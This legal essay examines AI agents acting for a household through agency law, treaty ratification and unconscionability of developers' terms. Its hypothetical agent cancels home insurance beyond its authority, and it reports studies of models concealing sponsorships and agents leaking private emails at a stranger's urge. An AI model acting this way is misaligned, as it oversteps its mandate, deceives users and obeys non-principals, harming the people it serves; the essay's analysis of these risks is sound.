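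Besides better interfaces, Desai and Riedl want developers to train models to respect the user's interests. They find that computer scientists have so far left the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest out of this training. They also want agents to explain their actions, so that users can reverse mistakes and sometimes prevent them. The household would very likely have saved $18,000 if the agent had sent the message "I am about to cancel your home insurance to save $200 a month" and someone had read it.

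### Whether software can owe duties

The main objection to the agency-law view is that it applies rules for trustworthy helpers to AI agents, which cannot be trustworthy helpers. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the comparison between the two fails at three points.

The relationship between a user and an AI agent is unclear. In human agency, one principal deals with one agent, and the law treats even a long chain of delegation as a series of such pairs. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may run it and a third may build the product around it, while the user only writes the instruction. All of them shape what the agent does, but the user has no contract with most of the companies and cannot see or change most of the settings.

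AI agents also cannot meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. If the household's agent had done this, it might have chosen an energy supplier that paid the developer. Other researchers found that agents released 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a non-owner said the request was urgent. This happened without any bribe, because the agents process the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, and their training rewards responsiveness.

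Liability cannot deter an agent that has nothing to lose, and it is hard to prove who caused a particular failure when many companies are involved.

Better training might reduce the favouritism and the leaks, which are specific to particular models. It would not give an agent assets or reduce the number of companies behind it. The objection is sound to that extent, and it defeats any proposal to treat AI agents as legal agents and leave the rest to existing law. The Restatement does not treat them as legal agents anyway. Under one of its comments, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent.

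But agency law contains rules on scope as well as duties, and a court can apply the scope rules without the duties. To decide whether "cut our costs by 10 percent" permitted the software to cancel insurance, a judge would need to interpret the household's instruction. The judge could ask what a loyal and sensible assistant would have understood it to mean, without finding that the software was loyal or understood anything. Courts routinely use imaginary reasonable people this way. Desai and Riedl similarly use agency law as a specification while rejecting its direct application to software.

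The reply also has a weakness, because if the agent is only an instrument, an insurer can say that the household cancelled its own policy with a faulty tool. Under the Restatement, the consequences for the user are the same as when any other instrument malfunctions. Someone who sends the wrong letter because of a faulty word processor has still sent it. The limits of the instruction would then matter mostly between the household and the developer, for example in deciding whether the product did what the household asked. They would affect the insurer only if a court extended apparent authority and estoppel to software by analogy, or a legislature did so by statute.

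### Permission the user cannot give

An agent's authority comes from the principal, so it cannot exceed the principal's own rights. A tenant, for example, cannot authorise an agent to sell the building. Online, users often hold accounts under another company's terms, which may forbid automated access.

Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over this point. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the site. According to the law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not the customers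 had.

According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity made two arguments on appeal. It argued that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, just as Apple does not access Amazon when someone opens the site in its Safari browser. It also argued that customers can authorise access to their own account information.

On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted the argument about who accesses the site and lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The panel worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can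 replace Amazon's. It limited the ruling to access under the hacking laws, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court refused its latest request and left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September and told customers in a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of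 misleading the appeals court.

As the case stands, Perplexity faces no ban under the hacking laws, but a customer's permission does not override the terms of that customer's account. Eric Goldman, an internet law scholar commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what this means for users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might bring its claims against them. Even without a lawsuit, users could lose their accounts, as Resy's customers can, and few people check whether a shop forbids agents before asking one to buy something.

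### How the doctrine applies to the household

The agent had implied authority to cancel the unused subscription, since any reasonable assistant would have done the same.

Whether the AI agent had authority to accept the energy contract depends on what was in the household's inbox. An assistant who did not know of any plan to move could reasonably accept a 24-month term. If the inbox contained three months of emails with an estate agent, a reasonable assistant would have asked about the exit fee first, so the contract was outside the AI agent's authority. The supplier could still hold the household to the contract if the household had made the order look genuine by giving the AI agent its name and payment details.

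The household might also ratify the contract without meaning to. Suppose the agent reports only that it found a tariff that saves $60 a month, and the household replies "great". The household does not know about the exit fee, which is a material fact, so its reply does not bind it to the contract unless it had reason to look further. If it later reads the contract and keeps the new rate, it has probably ratified the whole contract, including the fee. Here agency law is stricter than Article 8 of the UN Model Law, under which a court can remove a single unexpected term.

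The agent had no actual authority to cancel the insurance policy. The developer's best argument is that implied authority covers necessary steps, and the agent could not have reached 10 percent without cancelling. But a reasonable assistant would not think the household wanted to reach 10 percent whatever the consequences. The household wanted to be better off, and cancelling put its home at risk to save $200 a month. The comment on grave consequences supports this reading, although its examples do not include insurance. An assistant who had found only $100 of safe savings should have reported the shortfall and asked.

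It is less certain whether the cancellation took effect. If the insurer's terms treat logged-in requests as the customer's own, the household has probably lost its cover. Without such a term, the insurer would have to rely on something like estoppel and show that it changed its position for the worse. That might be hard if it had only stopped collecting a premium for a few weeks, since the household could offer to pay the missing $200. On that argument the policy would still have been in force when the pipe leaked, a better result than the household could expect under Article 8. The insurer would reply that the customer was using a tool, so no agent was involved.

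If the insurer won, a household that had used a human assistant could sue the assistant for exceeding the instruction. This household used an AI agent, so it would have to look for a claim against the developer under whatever terms it accepted when it installed the agent.

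## The view from treaty practice that consent must be confirmed or reread later

Agency law lets a principal approve an unauthorised act afterwards, as a remedy when something has gone wrong. Later approval is routine between states. An envoy negotiates and signs a treaty, and the government usually then decides whether to be bound by it. The treaty-practice view holds that a household that gives an AI agent a broad goal has also consented only provisionally, so it should get to confirm the agent's important acts. If it is too late for that, the view holds that a court should reread the consent in light of what the household understood when it consented and what has happened since.

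The case for confirming consent comes from the history of envoys, and the case for rereading it comes mostly from treaties between colonial governments and Indigenous peoples, where the two sides understood the text differently when they signed.

### Why rulers gave envoys full powers

According to the dispatches in British History Online's *Venice* (1919), the Venetian ambassador in London reported on 22 November 1630 that the latest letter from home was five weeks old, a delay people blamed on the plague. An envoy in that position could not ask for instructions on every clause. The other side also had little reason to make concessions to someone who could only carry messages.

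*Between private and public law* (Fedele, 2020) describes how medieval rulers dealt with this. Until well into the twelfth century, an envoy usually carried only a letter of credence, in which the sender asked the host to believe what the envoy said. The letter did not bind the sender. The host had to trust him to honour the deal, so rulers sent eminent men known to be close to them. Rulers then began to add a document, later called full powers, in which they authorised the envoy to conclude an agreement and promised in advance to uphold it. Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave one to the envoys who made peace with the rebellious Lombard cities in 1183, promising to accept whatever they accepted.

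Jurists worked out the rules by borrowing from the private law of agency. They distinguished agents with discretion from mere messengers, whom they compared to magpies repeating what they had heard. A general mandate over all of a principal's affairs gave rather limited powers unless it included a special clause, and it was of little use in diplomacy. Envoys normally needed a special mandate, and the jurists disagreed about how specific it had to be. Guillaume de Cun thought it had to name the exact situation and the person with whom the agent would deal, while Baldus de Ubaldis thought it enough to name the kind of act. The instruction "Switch us to a cheaper energy supplier" would satisfy Baldus but not Guillaume. "Cut our costs by 10 percent" would satisfy neither, because it names a result without naming an act.

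### When rulers had a duty to ratify

A ruler who had promised to uphold whatever the envoy agreed had little left to decide at ratification. In early modern Europe, ratification mainly confirmed that the envoy had signed properly, according to *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego* (Szymański, 2012), a Polish history of the subject. Writers such as Grotius and Wicquefort compared the ruler to a private principal, who must honour what an agent does within the mandate. Ratification usually followed quickly. Spain and Portugal signed a boundary treaty on 13 January 1750, which Spain ratified two days later and Portugal on 26 January. In earlier times, parties had taken hostages to ensure ratification, according to *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties*. *The Retroactive Effect of the Ratification of Treaties* (Jones, 1935) examines a doctrine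 that even dated the treaty's force back to the signature.

The only generally accepted ground for refusing to ratify was that the envoy had exceeded instructions. This was hard on the other side because, as Fedele notes, medieval instructions were meant only for the envoy to see. The other side could read the sweeping promise in the full powers and then find that the ruler was relying on a document it had never seen.

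### The Regensburg peace of 1630

In 1630, France and the Habsburgs were fighting in northern Italy over who should inherit the duchy of Mantua. On 13 October, two French envoys signed a peace with the Habsburg emperor at Regensburg. They were the diplomat Brûlart de Léon and Father Joseph, a Capuchin friar close to France's chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu. The treaty declared a general peace, although the envoys pointed out that their authority was limited beyond the Italian conflict, according to Malettke in *France's Imperial Policy during the Thirty Year's War*.

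Richelieu objected above all to the treaty's breadth. It would have freed the emperor's troops in Italy to fight Sweden, and it would have stopped France from helping the Swedes. At the time, Richelieu was trying to build a new alliance against the Habsburgs.

France's official reason for rejecting the treaty was that its envoys had exceeded their instructions. The French ambassador in London read a Venetian colleague a letter of 31 October from a French secretary of state that said so. It added that the king's council approved no part of what the envoys had negotiated, and that they had signed only to show their own private desire for peace. At the same time, people at the English court were saying that the army commanders in Italy had approved the treaty and that the besieged fortress of Casale was practically relieved. If that was true, soldiers were acting on a peace that their own government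 had rejected.

France soon dropped its outright refusal. Malettke reports that it offered to carry out the articles on Italy and keep negotiating. A private principal could not have insisted on carrying out only those articles, because a principal must ratify all of a transaction or none of it. Two treaties signed at Cherasco in 1631 settled the war over Mantua.

The objection about authority was probably genuine, since the envoys had raised it themselves, but it was also convenient. Richelieu complained mostly about what the treaty would do to French policy, and if it had suited France, nobody in Paris would have had much reason to check it against the instructions. Any rule that lets a principal claim, after seeing the result, that an agent exceeded its authority carries the risk that the principal will object only when the result is unwelcome. A household, for example, could wait to see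 where energy prices go before deciding whether to object.

### How ratification became a free decision

In 1737, the Dutch jurist Bynkershoek argued that the sovereign's ratification, rather than the envoy's signature, concluded a treaty. The idea had little influence until the American and French Revolutions. Once an elected assembly had a say in ratification, as the US Senate does, its vote could hardly be a formality, and governments stopped regarding ratification as a duty. Szymański lists the benefits of ratification: a calm second look at the text, a check on the negotiators, parliamentary control and a chance for the public to learn what the treaty says.

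The United States government used this freedom to accept the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo. In April 1847, during the war between the United States and Mexico, President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, to negotiate peace. In October, Polk ordered Trist home. The order took about six weeks to arrive, and by then Trist believed that peace was close and that leaving would lose the chance for it. He told the Mexicans about the recall, stayed anyway, and signed a treaty on 2 February 1848. Mexico gave up about half its territory, and the United States agreed to pay $15 million.

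Polk was furious with Trist, but the terms largely matched the original instructions, so Polk sent the treaty to the Senate. The Senate approved it in March, after striking out an article that protected Mexican land grants. Mexico then had to decide whether to accept the changed text. The two governments exchanged ratifications on 30 May, almost four months after the signature.

Trist had no authority when he signed the treaty, and both sides knew it. If ratification had only been a check on the envoy's authority, the treaty would have failed, but Polk could also consider whether the United States wanted the result. A household could do the same with a good energy contract that its agent had no permission to sign. The treaty is a poor example of free consent by Mexico, though, because Mexico agreed to it while American troops were occupying its capital.

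### The present rules on envoys

In *First Report on the Law of Treaties*, Waldock (1962) still listed ratification among the controversial matters that the UN's drafters had left unresolved. The main rules are now in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention sets out who can act for a state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need full powers, the document that authorizes someone to represent the state. An ambassador can settle the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but normally needs them to bind the state. Full powers are also unnecessary if the states' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to dispense with them. Hutchinson, in *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention*, repeats a remark that this is the only article connecting treaties with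 the actions of human beings.

Full powers can also matter when a state ends a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), on which states based the Convention, defines full powers broadly enough to include termination. A government that receives a notice of termination from a junior official can therefore ask for proof that the official may send it. An insurer that receives a cancellation through its website usually has only a login as evidence of authority.

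If someone without authority under Article 7 signs a treaty, Article 8 gives the signature no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Article 8 would apply to Trist's signature today.

Under Article 14, a state is bound by ratification in four situations:

- The treaty provides for ratification.
- The negotiating states agreed in some other way to require it.
- The envoy signed subject to ratification.
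- The envoy's full powers, or something said during the negotiations, showed that the state intended to sign on that basis.

Szymański reads this as the end of an older presumption that a treaty needs ratification even if its text doesn't say so. A state that wants to review a treaty after signing it now has to arrange this before or at signing, because a signature can also be final if the parties intend it to be. Envoys were already making such arrangements in November 1630, when the English ambassador in Madrid told a Venetian colleague that he had signed a peace with Spain only *ad referendum*, meaning subject to his king's approval.

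Article 18 covers the time between signature and ratification. A state that has signed subject to ratification can still refuse to join, but until it makes that intention clear, it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Under Article 47, a state whose envoy ignores a restriction on their authority to consent is still bound, unless the state told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. This removes most of the unfairness of the old excuse that an envoy had exceeded their authority. At Regensburg, the envoys' own statement about their authority might have been enough notice.

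Articles 8 and 47 can give opposite results for an AI agent. If the household's agent had no authority to deal with the insurer, the cancellation resembles Trist's signature and has no effect without the household's approval. If the household gave the agent a working login with an unspoken limit, the cancellation resembles a signature in breach of a secret restriction, and the household is bound. The insurer would argue the second, and on these facts it would have the stronger case.

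### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Confirmation helps only if the principal understands what it is confirming. On 6 February 1840, representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed a treaty at Waitangi in New Zealand. By the end of the year, more than 500 chiefs had signed, nearly all on copies in Māori. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward had translated the English draft overnight, and the two texts differ on the most important points.

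| Subject | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Government (Article 1) | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". | The chiefs give the Crown *kawanatanga*, usually translated as government or governorship. |
| What Māori keep (Article 2) | Māori keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property. | The Crown guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over lands, villages and everything treasured. |
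| Land sales (Article 2) | The Crown has an exclusive right to buy land that the owners wish to sell. | The chiefs agree to sell land to the Crown, but the wording does not clearly exclude other buyers. |

A chief who kept full authority over land and villages had little reason to think that sovereignty over them had passed to somebody else.

In 1975, New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori claims and told it to apply the treaty's "principles" but did not define them, as *The Principles of the Treaty* explains. A 2001 guide to those principles described the treaty as an exchange of sovereignty for the guarantee of *tino rangatiratanga*. In 2014, after an inquiry into claims from the far north, the Tribunal found instead that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty. It found that they agreed to share power with a governor who would control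 the British settlers, while they kept authority over their own people and territories. The Tribunal relied on the Māori text and on what the chiefs were told by British officials and missionaries, who stressed protection and said little about a transfer of sovereignty.

The finding had limited legal effect. The Tribunal did not decide how the Crown had acquired the sovereignty it exercises today, and the government replied that this sovereignty was not in question. The courts have given the treaty more effect where a statute allows it. In 1987, the Court of Appeal applied an Act that mentioned the treaty's principles. It held that the Crown must act reasonably and in good faith towards Māori and make informed decisions, which requires some consultation.

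### Reading treaties as the tribes understood them

More directly, American courts must read the words of a treaty with an Indian tribe "in the sense in which they would naturally be understood by the Indians", and not as lawyers would read them. The US Supreme Court said this in Jones v. Meehan (1899), a case about an 1863 treaty that set aside 640 acres for Moose Dung, a Chippewa chief. His son later leased part of the land, and the Court held that the family owned it outright and did not need the government's approval. The Court read the treaty this way because the United States had skilled negotiators, drafted the text in its own language and employed the interpreter.

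The Court applied the same approach in Herrera v. Wyoming (2019). An 1868 treaty let the Crow Tribe hunt on "unoccupied lands of the United States". Wyoming convicted Clayvin Herrera, a member of the tribe, of hunting elk out of season in Bighorn National Forest. It argued that the right had ended when Wyoming became a state, or that creating the forest had made the land occupied. The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that the Crow would have understood "unoccupied" to mean free of settlers' homes, and that creating a national forest did not settle the land. The Court sent the case back, where Wyoming could still argue that the spot where Herrera hunted was occupied or that it needed to regulate hunting in the forest for conservation.

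Judges can use the rule to interpret a promise but not to add one. Congress can still end a treaty right if it makes its intention clear.

### An annuity that stayed at $4

In July 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada decided Ontario v. Restoule, which concerned a promise whose amount the parties had deliberately left open. In 1850, the Anishinaabe of the upper Great Lakes ceded a vast territory to the Crown in return for yearly payments. Under the treaties, the payments would rise if the land produced enough wealth for the Crown to pay more without loss, up to about $4 per person "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". The Crown raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and has not raised it since, despite the mining and logging that followed.

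The Crown argued that any increase above $4 was a matter of grace. The Court agreed that the Crown had discretion over the amount, but held that it must use that discretion honourably, which includes considering from time to time whether to pay more. The Crown had failed to do so for almost 150 years, and the Court called the $4 payments a mockery of the treaty promise. One group of First Nations had already settled its claim for past payments for C$10 billion. The Court gave the Crown six months to negotiate a settlement with the other group or set an amount itself, which the courts could then review.

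Restoule differs from Waitangi because the Crown knew what the treaties said, and the problem was how it later used a broad power. The Court reviewed that conduct without having to find that the parties had foreseen modern mining revenues. A company that gives itself broad discretion in an agent's terms, for example to decide which actions need approval, could face a similar question about how it has used that discretion.

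### How hard it is to get out of a treaty

These cases all left the treaty in force and changed what it required. A state that wants to escape altogether faces much stricter rules.

Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke an error only if it concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was made and that formed an essential basis of its consent. The state cannot rely on an error it helped to cause or should have noticed, so a household that forgot to tell its agent about a planned move would struggle to invoke one. A leak that happened after the cancellation would not count as an error either, because Article 48 does not cover bad predictions.

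Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. In 1997, the International Court of Justice refused to release Hungary from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the fall of communism, the project's weaker economics and new environmental knowledge, but the Court found these insufficient even together. A burst pipe would fall far short of this standard, because leaks are among the things people insure against.

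This strictness protects parties that have relied on a treaty, and the same protection suits a supplier that has bought energy for a new customer. Treaty practice therefore gives little support for letting a household escape a binding contract merely because its agent surprised it. The household would need a right to confirm the contract before it became binding, or a good argument about what the words meant.

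### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments could spend four months ratifying the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo because they make few treaties of that size, but a household could not spend that long on every act of its agent. Even governments look for ways to avoid ratification. Szymański argues that its rigid requirements encouraged simpler kinds of agreement, including the executive agreements that US presidents make without sending a treaty to the Senate. A user who keeps getting approval prompts may likewise tell the agent to stop asking.

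Confirmation is also useless if the act has already done its damage. A treaty that needs ratification normally has no binding force until the states ratify it, and the negotiators know this. A cancellation on an insurer's website may take effect within seconds, and the insurer does not know that anyone regards it as provisional. Also, if a household could refuse to confirm the cancellation after a pipe had leaked, it would pay premiums only when it needed the cover.

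Confirmation must also come from someone other than the envoy. This is obvious for states, but an AI agent that reads its user's email could click a confirmation link itself.

The comparison with Indigenous treaties is weaker. In those treaties, the counterparty was the stronger party, and it wrote the text, supplied the interpreter and took the land. Many peoples signed under military or economic pressure, and governments often broke their promises however the text was read. Better translation would not have prevented most of that harm, and an unexpected exit fee does a household no comparable harm. Private law has its own rules for unfair bargains between people of unequal power.

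The insurer also differs from those governments. It is larger than the household, but it did not write the instruction, and its only obvious gain from the cancellation was an end to its risk. The developer is more like those governments, because it writes the permission screens and terms of service, knows far more than the user about what the agent may do, and profits when users grant broad permissions. The reason for the rule in Jones v. Meehan applies to those documents. If the developer asks the household to let the agent "manage your accounts", a court should ask what an ordinary household would take that to mean. The rule does not help with "cut our costs by 10 percent", because the household chose those words.

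### Which of the household's acts need confirming

The lesson about envoys applies best to acts that are important, infrequent and able to wait. The rule on secret limits also applies, and it suggests that an agent should show its limits to the businesses it deals with. The spending permission that Rida describes, which outsiders can verify, is a small-scale version of an envoy's full powers. A more detailed permission could add that any contract longer than a year, or any cancellation of insurance, has no effect until the household confirms it.

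The agent can cancel the unused subscription without advance confirmation and then report what it has done. A household that objects can subscribe again the same day.

Ratification suits the energy contract well. The agent could agree to the tariff subject to the household's confirmation, as the English ambassador did in Madrid, and tell the household about the 24-month term and the $400 fee. A household about to move would refuse or ask for different terms, although the supplier could reject any change, as Mexico could in 1848. Consumers in the European Union already have a similar right, since they can withdraw within 14 days from most contracts made online. A short deadline would keep the household from delaying confirmation while it watches the market for a better price.

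If the agent signed without any such condition and the withdrawal period has passed, rereading the contract is unlikely to help the user. For example, a householder and a lawyer would understand a stated exit fee of $400 in much the same way.

The insurance cancellation should have required confirmation before it took effect. Because the household had not disclosed its limits, the approach in Article 47 would hold it to the cancellation in its dealings with the insurer. It could still argue against the developer that nobody would read permission to manage accounts as permission to leave the house uninsured. Confirmation would have been much cheaper. If the agent had requested the cancellation with a two-week delay and sent a message to the household's phone, the wait would have cost about $92 in premiums, and the policy would have covered a leak during those two weeks.

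## The view from unconscionability that one-sided grants should not be enforced

If the household wants the agent's developer to pay for the leak, it must first address the terms it accepted when it installed the agent. Such terms usually make the user responsible for whatever the agent does and cap the developer's liability at a few hundred dollars. On the view from unconscionability, a court should not enforce terms this one-sided. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract or clause, whereas the rule for Indigenous treaties changes how a court reads the words.

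### Williams v. Walker-Thomas and section 2-302

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from the Walker-Thomas furniture store in Washington, D.C. The store's printed contract spread each payment over everything she had bought there, so she still owed a little on every item until she had paid for all of them. She had paid about $1,400 of the roughly $1,800 total when she fell behind, soon after buying a $515 stereo. The store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. It knew that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month.

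In 1965, the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges can refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when it was made. The court looked for "an absence of meaningful choice" on one side and terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court for findings rather than striking out the clause itself.

The judges took guidance from section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that most states adopted in the 1960s. The section, which covers sales of goods, lets a court reject the whole contract, drop the offending clause or limit the clause's effect. According to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a history of the doctrine in California, judges who disliked a contract had previously relied on "covert tools", such as a strained reading of its words. The official test is circular, because clauses are unconscionable if they are so one-sided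 as to be unconscionable in the circumstances that existed when the parties made the contract.

Courts made the test usable by dividing it into two parts. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the contract came about, including any pressure, unequal bargaining power or hidden terms. Substantive unconscionability concerns the terms themselves, such as an extortionate price or a clause that unreasonably shifts a risk. Most courts require some of both kinds.

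### California's sliding scale

California courts decide far more of these cases than courts in other states, and California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. The courts use a sliding scale, requiring less of one kind of unfairness when there is more of the other. In Carboni v. Arrospide (1991), a desperate borrower agreed to pay 200 percent interest on a $99,000 loan. The lender had done little wrong beyond making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the rate was ten times the usual one, and the court refused to enforce it.

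The California Supreme Court endorsed the scale in Armendariz v. Foundation Health (2000). An employer had required its employees to take their claims to arbitration, a private substitute for court, while keeping its own right to sue. The court said the scale works in both directions, but for almost two decades judges mostly used it as in Carboni, to strike down very harsh terms.

In OTO v. Kho (2019), by contrast, the court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because the worker who signed it had no reasonable opportunity to understand the bargain. His employer expected him to sign at once and without questions, the text was tiny and dense, and any time he spent reading it would have reduced his pay. The court thought the terms might have been acceptable in other circumstances. Justice Chin dissented, arguing that the majority had distorted the doctrine.

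### The Canadian test in Uber v. Heller

David Heller delivered food for Uber in Toronto and earned about C$400 to C$600 a week. Uber's standard agreement sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands, which would have cost him about US$14,500 in fees to begin. In 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada held the arbitration clause invalid, and most of the judges relied on unconscionability.

The majority required an inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain that resulted from it. An inequality exists when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests while making the contract. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. The majority did not require gross unfairness, or proof that the stronger party knew it was taking advantage of the weaker one. Not having to prove knowledge would help someone suing an AI developer,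 who would rarely find a written admission that the developer was exploiting its users.

### Two contracts that the doctrine might reach

Unconscionability could apply to the agreement in which the household accepted responsibility for whatever followed from its instruction to "cut our costs by 10 percent," or to a contract that the agent made with somebody else. The doctrine does not apply directly to the instruction, because the instruction is not a contract term and the household wrote it.

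The user would plead unconscionability against the developer, because the developer wrote the terms of their agreement. Winning would not release the household from its energy contract, because the supplier had no part in those terms.

Either side of a contract made by an agent might plead unconscionability. The household could argue that the energy supplier's terms were oppressive. But an agent can also be the tougher negotiator. Meta says that Muse can sell a user's car for more. If Muse wore down an inexperienced buyer until they paid twice what the car was worth, the buyer could plead unconscionability against the user. Under the Canadian test, it would not be a defence that the user knew nothing about the conversation.

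### What the terms of present agents say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions dots take, the content they share and the transactions they make. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes. If a payment goes wrong, the user must promptly tell the bank or payment provider.

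The cap on liability is in a separate document, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which has different versions for different regions. The version for most countries outside the United States and Europe limits OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account, and users may not join a class action.

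Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all actions that Claude takes and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". They also tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. That advice is sensible for a chatbot's answer, which a user can check before using, but an agent may cancel a policy before anyone can check. The terms also require users to cover Anthropic's losses if a third party makes a claim over their use of the service.

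Loyal Agents, a research project, compared these consumer terms with those of Google and xAI in April 2026. It found that all four companies shifted risk to users without expressly accepting a duty of loyalty, and that paying for a better plan made no material difference.

| Company | What the terms put on the user | Most the company will pay (the greater of) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Responsibility for an agent's actions and transactions, and a duty to oversee it | 12 months' fees or $100 |
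| Anthropic | Responsibility for all actions | 6 months' fees or $100 |
| Google | Responsibility for the account, with the service provided "as is" | 12 months' fees or $200 |
| xAI | Use at the user's sole risk | Fees paid or $100 |

Meta, or a partner it found, has taken on a little more of the risk. The cover on Muse's purchases through Link also includes price drops and free returns, though it would not help with a cancelled insurance policy. Elsewhere Meta has left the risk with users, as is usual. Digital Today reported in March that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, changed its terms a few days after Meta bought it and now tells users to take full responsibility for what their agents do.

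Kim argues in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* that terms like these shift rights from users to companies and liability from companies to users. Kim expects them to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future, because courts and legislators have yet to decide who is liable for an agent's acts. Online tracking is a precedent. Kim says companies built it on terms of service while lawmakers and courts worried about stifling innovation.

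Kim would let companies set rules for the use of their products but not exempt themselves from liability. Courts would separate terms that assert the company's property rights from terms that reduce rights the user already has, then look at who suffered the harm and what caused it. The property terms would apply to harm suffered by users. For harm to third parties, the company would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. A cap on liability reduces the user's existing rights, so on Kim's approach courts should give it little deference.

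### The argument that these terms are unconscionable

A user who dislikes one company's terms will find much the same terms at the others. Loyal Agents describes an alternative in which a provider accepts defined duties of loyalty, disclosure or confirmation, but none of the four companies offered this to consumers.

Few users know what they have accepted. *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which consumers opened software licence agreements on only 0.08 percent of visits. Reading the terms would not help much with an agent anyway. Williams could in principle have worked out from her contract what the store would take if she missed a payment, but a household could not learn from an agent's terms that "cut our costs" might lead it to cancel their home insurance.

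The terms also leave the household with almost all of the loss. At $20 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees is $240, about 1.3 percent of the household's $18,000 loss, and a six-month cap is $120. Yet the developer can learn from millions of tasks which actions go wrong and add a check for all its users at once, while the household sees only its own agent. The duty to review makes this worse, because people buy an agent so that they don't have to review everything. Axios reports that Meta's own executives worry about users approving requests by reflex.

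The unconscionability argument is stronger against the cap than against the sentence that makes users responsible. The law of automated contracting would usually hold the user responsible for an order anyway, but the cap protects the developer even when the developer's own carelessness caused the loss. A court using section 2-302 as a guide could enforce the sentence on user responsibility and strike out the cap.

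Developers have a reasonable defence of the cap too. A company charging $20 a month cannot easily insure every home that uses its product, and one bad update could harm thousands of households in the same week. Cherry quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote in 2008 that in a competitive market "onerous terms just lead to lower prices". But competition only lowers prices in this way if at least some customers compare the terms, and hardly any open them.

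Users also have more choice than the worker in Kho, who needed his job, because nobody has to use an AI agent to pay their bills. Those who do can limit its power. According to Axios, Muse's settings distinguish permission to read from permission to change things, so a household could let an agent look at its insurance but not cancel it. These settings limit what can go wrong but don't change the cap.

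### How often the plea succeeds

Boliek (2022), in *Upgrading Unconscionability*, read 814 court decisions that cited one of two leading cases, Williams or A & M Produce v. FMC. The latter brought the sliding scale to California in 1982. The table leaves out repeat decisions and a few with other outcomes.

| Case cited | Type of term | Plea succeeded | Plea failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
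| Williams | Arbitration | 17 | 56 | 23% |
| Williams | Other | 54 | 156 | 26% |
| A & M Produce | Arbitration | 103 | 103 | 50% |
| A & M Produce | Other | 24 | 93 | 21% |

Boliek gives much lower success rates for terms unrelated to arbitration, 14.8 percent for the Williams group and 5.3 percent for the A & M Produce group. Those figures divide the successes by every decision in the group, including the arbitration cases and the repeats. Of the pleas that a court decided, between a fifth and a quarter succeeded. Those odds are poor for someone paying a lawyer, but not hopeless. The sample also leaves out settled disputes, and cases that cite a famous precedent may differ from the rest.

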